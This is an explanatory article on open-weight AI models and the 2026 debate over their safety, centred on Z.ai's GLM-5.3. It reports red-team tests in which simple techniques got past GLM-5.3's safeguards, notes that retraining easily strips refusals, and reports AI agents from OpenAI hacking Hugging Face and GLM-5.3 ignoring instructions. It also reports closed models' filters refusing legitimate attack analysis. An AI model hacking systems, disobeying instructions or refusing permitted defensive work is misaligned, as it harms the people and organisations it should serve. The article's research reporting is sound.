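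Averages also hide large differences between tasks. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, each solved 69% of the tasks on a software engineering test, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model 74%. But on a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%.

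The same summary shows why list prices can mislead. Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, more than eleven times as much. But in the software test, GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41, about three times as much.

### Why other Chinese laboratories followed

The second part of the claim has the strongest support. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, the search company Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent released eight to nine times as many as before. Alibaba was the exception because it had been giving away Qwen models well before R1.

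The Chinese companies' motives were largely commercial. According to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, AI was probably a fringe issue for the Chinese government until DeepSeek's success, and companies chose open releases themselves to catch up with American competitors and win users quickly. Government support followed with the "AI+" plan of August 2025. Liang, however, told 36Kr that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned a company respect.

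Moonshot had a further reason to open its models in July 2026. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing power. By opening a model, a laboratory short of chips can reach customers through other companies' computers.

### Adoption abroad

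Chinese open models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen accounted for almost a billion of the Chinese total. Developers also build on Qwen more than on any other model. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories. By the end of November, the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000.

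Downloads are a poor guide to who uses the most capable models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a Chinese article on the same summer report, notes that models with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83% of downloads for which the size is known, while those with more than 100 billion make up 1%. The lead also belongs mostly to one company. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that adoption of the newer Chinese suppliers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, was quite limited.

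Use of the larger models has probably grown since. Companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models, 华尔街见闻 reports. Many of these were only compressed copies or conversions for particular chips, so the count overstates how much new work builds on Chinese pretraining.

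### The American response

Days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online question session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. *OpenAI has finally released open-weight language models* (Grace Huckins, 5 August 2025) covers the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They scored about as well as the company's smaller closed models on several benchmarks. Casey Dvorak of OpenAI said that most of its business customers already used open models from other developers, and that OpenAI wanted to fill that gap in its range. Altman's remark suggests that R1 was part of the reason for the release, though OpenAI had lost those customers' business to Llama as well as to Chinese models.

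By late 2026 more American companies were releasing model weights, including Nvidia, Thinking Machines, Reflection and, once again, Meta. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, became the strongest American open model on Raschka's index, about three months behind the best Chinese one. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) suggests that the United States bet on having the most advanced models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

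### Censorship and reliance on Chinese suppliers

DeepSeek's models avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or follow the government's line on them. Some of this filtering happens in DeepSeek's own app and does not affect people who run the model elsewhere, but the rest is in the weights. Chen reported in *Quantum physicists have shrunk and "de-censored" DeepSeek R1* (19 November 2025) that the Spanish company Multiverse Computing had tried to remove this built-in censorship, which users of a closed model could not do. The company made a version of R1 that was 55% smaller and tested it on about 25 politically sensitive questions, using an OpenAI model as the judge. It said the answers were comparable to those of Western models. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, warned Chen that censorship enters at every stage of training, so such a small test could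 not show that it was gone.

It is unclear whether Chinese companies will keep releasing open models. Some of their reasons for doing so weaken as they succeed. A laboratory that has caught up has less need to attract attention, and one with enough chips would rather sell access itself. In September 2025 Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, while it went on releasing smaller ones. Meta now treats Muse Wonder in much the same way. But competition encourages Chinese companies to stay open, because one that closes its models gives its users a reason to switch to another that hasn't.

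In 2023 Heaven warned that open developers would be stranded if a few rich companies stopped sharing. Meta did stop, for sixteen months, but in that time developers received Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3, several generations of Qwen, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Heaven was right that they would need somebody else's pretraining, though he had little reason in 2023 to expect so much of it to come from China. DeepSeek's method doesn't remove that need because, like LoRA, it cheaply improves an expensive model. If the Chinese laboratories closed their next models, developers would depend mainly on American companies for new ones, and the best open American model was about six months behind the leading closed models in December 2026.

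## Whether releasing model weights is safe

Groups that cannot afford pretraining need others to keep publishing model weights. Will Douglas Heaven's May 2023 feature already included most of the positions on whether anyone should.

### The positions of 2023

Joelle Pineau of Meta told MIT Technology Review, "You have to make a trade-off between transparency and safety." Meta did not release models trained on Facebook users' data, because they might leak private information, and it released some others for research only. The LLaMA leak had just shown how hard it was to enforce a research licence. Pineau also thought openness could make models better. She told her researchers to start each project as if they would publish it, because this set a higher standard for the data and the design.

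Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she was not "an open-source evangelist". She gave nonconsensual pornography as an example of harm, calling it one of the main uses of image-making AI. She favoured "responsible democratization", in which developers control each release according to how much damage the model could do. Hugging Face had recently begun requiring people to request approval before downloading many of the models on its site.

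OpenAI's staff were warier. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher there, said that an open release had once interested only "a small group of tinkerers", but could now speed up development and "lead to a race to the bottom". She worried partly that other developers might take less care if they had to keep up. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety teams, thought AI researchers' habit of sharing came from academia and might need to change "a little bit". OpenAI had a commercial reason to think so, but Stella Biderman of the nonprofit EleutherAI also saw "real potential dangers" in public releases and said she was less critical of OpenAI than people assumed.

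Apart from Margaret Mitchell's example, these were mostly worries about what might happen. Nobody in the feature tried to measure how much more harm people could do with open models than without them.

### Marginal risk

In 2024 researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere argued that the risk of releasing model weights should be measured as marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. To estimate it, an analyst first describes a specific threat, then asks how much of it exists without open models and how well current defences cope. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open models make the threat worse and how hard it would be to defend against the increase. The analyst also has to state the assumptions behind the answer.

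The researchers' main example was biological weapons. A paper from MIT had claimed that AI could increase the danger, but a member of the group told Princeton Engineering (2024) that the information in the paper, which came from open models, was widely available online, including on Wikipedia. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI then tested whether people with a language model were better at finding the information needed to make such weapons than people with only the internet. Neither found a significant improvement, as Stanford HAI explains. The group's wider review found "very little evidence" that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did.

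The same test produces a different result for sexual images of children. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who worked on the framework, told Tech Brew (2024) that much of the AI-generated material came specifically from open models such as Stable Diffusion. The images are harmful in themselves, and the police also have to work out which ones show a real child who needs rescuing. Police capacity will not grow tenfold to match the number of images.

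A low marginal risk in 2024 was weak evidence about the risk of later models, which were the main concern of some advocates of restriction. In a passage quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI accepted that open-sourcing had historically done more good than harm, but worried about highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future". Both sides could therefore be right about the models of 2024 and still disagree on how to handle much stronger ones.

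### The argument for restriction in 2026

The magazine returned to the subject in *Open models have real benefits. Do they outweigh the risks?* (13 October 2026). According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the article presents the dispute as a public fight between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. The occasion was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic had described as a major cyberattack risk.

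People who favor caution argue that closed developers have more control over misuse. Anthropic, for example, runs automated systems that screen requests to its models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and it can shut down a customer's account. A developer can't do either once people have downloaded its model. Opponents reply that screening is crude, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question.

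Nobody disputes that a release is permanent. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private systems that no one monitors. But AISI also counts permanence as a benefit, because users can rely on a model that no provider can change or discontinue. How much the loss of control matters depends on how dangerous the model is.

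A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but researchers have shown that retraining a safe open model to comply is surprisingly easy, as Newsroom America reports from the article. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists Z.ai's precautions: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two protect a service that Z.ai runs, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the training and can try to undo it.

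Open models can still be fairly secure against outsiders trying to hijack them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested this on Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 while it was working as an agent for a user. Publicly known attacks never succeeded, and the model was probably more robust than other open-weight models, though less so than the American closed models in the comparison. This robustness protects the user from attackers but doesn't stop the user from harming others with the model.

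### How capable GLM-5.3 is

The importance of these points depends on whether open models can do serious damage. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August, Baptista and Chen reported the company's results alongside those for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

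| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws in code | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. This somewhat favours defenders, who need to find a flaw to repair it, while attackers must also exploit it.

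Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own from start to finish. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). The difference is small enough to be chance.

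Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past each model's safeguards, as an attacker would. Simple techniques worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team concluded from this that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they added that it could also help defenders.

The result on safeguards probably matters less than the result on capability, because even if GLM-5.3 had refused every request in the test, a determined user could have retrained it to comply. Strong refusals in an open model mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

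Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it helps that others have tested the model. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment of 17 September that Fasano and colleagues cite. In October the security company Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. "At least once" is a generous standard, and the model never completed the other ten, so it is some way from being a dependable attacker. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions.

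### Whether the harm has arrived

The case for restriction also depends on the marginal risk being large, which is the part with the least evidence. In theory, GLM-5.3 adds more risk than the open models of 2024 did, because those models offered information that anyone could find online, whereas a criminal in September 2026 could not simply sign up for Mythos. But defenders had nearly five months to prepare before Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April through Project Glasswing, and they had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

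Nathan Lambert of Ai2 argued on 6 October that the alarm had been exaggerated. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He suggested that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with security incidents accelerating but not jumping suddenly.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence, however. Criminals do not usually announce which tools they used, and investigators cannot inspect a model that ran on private computers. Planning a large intrusion can also take longer than a month.

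Lambert soon had doubts too. Later in October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, he wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. In the examples he had collected, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Lambert found Mowshowitz's prediction more reasonable.

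A sharp rise in disclosures may show defenders at work, since each one means that somebody has found a flaw and its owner can now fix it. It also gives attackers a list of flaws that many organisations will be slow to fix. Lambert cited an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and that finding a flaw is only one of several steps. Both points were also true before AI, but few people could find such flaws then.

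Lambert made the dispute easier to settle by treating warnings about current open-weight models as predictions of harm on an unprecedented scale, which events could prove wrong. By the end of October, events had neither disproved those predictions nor shown Lambert to be right.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open models also make arguments that don't depend on the risk being small. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power and to treat the technology as a public good. A government or hospital with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model without a company's consent. Amir Ghavi, a lawyer for several AI companies, made a similar point to Heaven in 2023, saying he preferred a broad system of checks to "concentrating power in the hands of a few."

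This argument is strongest for people who cannot trust whoever runs the service. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a 2026 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls open-weight models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. That is too strong, since authoritarian governments can download the same models, and the Chinese ones are censored. But an activist who runs a model on a private machine at least avoids sending questions to a company that might have to hand them over. Open weights still do little to reduce the concentration of pretraining in a few companies.

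A second argument compares open models with Linux, the open-source operating system. A large community finds and repairs vulnerabilities in Linux, and some experts told the magazine that open models could become safer in the same way. The comparison holds for finding problems, because AISI says that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, need access to the weights. It is weaker for repairs. A programmer can read the Linux code to find and replace a faulty line, but no one can yet read a model's weights that way. And unlike Linux users, who want the repaired version, people misusing a model will keep the old one.

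The best evidence for openness in the October article comes from Hugging Face, which AI agents from OpenAI hacked in July 2026. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their questions set off the models' security filters, which could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff used an open model instead. The case also suggests that closed models are not always safer, because the attacking agents belonged to a closed developer.

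This is only one incident, and the closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic offer a partial remedy by letting organisations register to use the models that are best at security work. A company that had registered in advance might have got its answers. But smaller organisations may not think of registering until they are under attack, and they would still need a competitor or supplier to approve them.

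AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues from these benefits that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It also argues that governments should weigh proven risks against the benefits. Waiting for proof is sensible for most technologies because regulators can still order a recall, but once model weights are released, proof of harm may come too late for a restriction to work. However, a strict precautionary rule could block useful models indefinitely over harms that never happen. Much of the disagreement is about which of these mistakes would be worse.

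### What the companies stand to gain

Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. If thousands of companies run models themselves, Nvidia has more potential customers for its chips and depends less on a handful of very large ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper alternative for some programming work.

People have long suspected that safety warnings serve to keep out competitors. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, also quoted by CSET, accused companies that would rather not compete with open source of persuading policymakers to require licences for large models. But Anthropic limited access to its own Mythos models, which cost it potential sales and suggests that its concern is genuine. Neither motive changes the test results, so a company's interests are a better reason to doubt its preferred policy than its measurements. CAISI, which sells nothing, agreed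 with Anthropic that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable.

### Middle courses

Researchers are looking for ways to publish weights with less danger. One way is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. A user who removes the model's refusals then gains less, because the model can't provide the missing information. But a user may be able to supply that information later. Filtering also suits biology better than computer security, because programmers need nearly the same skill to find mistakes in their own code as attackers need to find them in someone else's.

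Another approach is to make a model tamper-resistant, so that further training does not easily remove its safeguards. According to a recent preprint that the magazine cited, no current method could withstand every attack. Partial resistance still makes tampering harder, but one person who succeeds can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

Many experts therefore advocate staged release, in which a developer restricts access to a model at first and widens it as evidence of safety accumulates. Margaret Mitchell proposed something similar in 2023. Z.ai tried a short version with GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners test the model for two weeks before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* on DeepLearning.AI. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety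 as a reason for delaying an open release.

Security teams can repair some flaws in two weeks, but many organisations take longer than that just to install the repairs. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay in advance, which makes it more like a waiting period than a release that depends on test results. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, even after earlier stages. Staged release works best as a way of giving defenders time, provided that they use it and that nobody leaks the model first.

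### The debate in Washington

American officials were already divided before GLM-5.3 appeared. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write that Washington saw advanced open models as strategically valuable but that policymakers had done little about the risks.

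By October the debate had grown to include calls for a ban on open models. Lambert thought the lack of known attacks had weakened the case for a ban. He also worried that exaggerated language about Mythos had led the federal government to see such models as weapons.

A US ban on publishing powerful weights would bind Meta, Amazon and Nvidia but not Z.ai, and it could not remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have. The United States could instead forbid its own companies to use Chinese models. That might address worries about relying on Chinese suppliers, but it would deprive law-abiding companies of a defensive tool that attackers could still use. Washington would need the cooperation of Chinese developers or their government to delay the next similar model.
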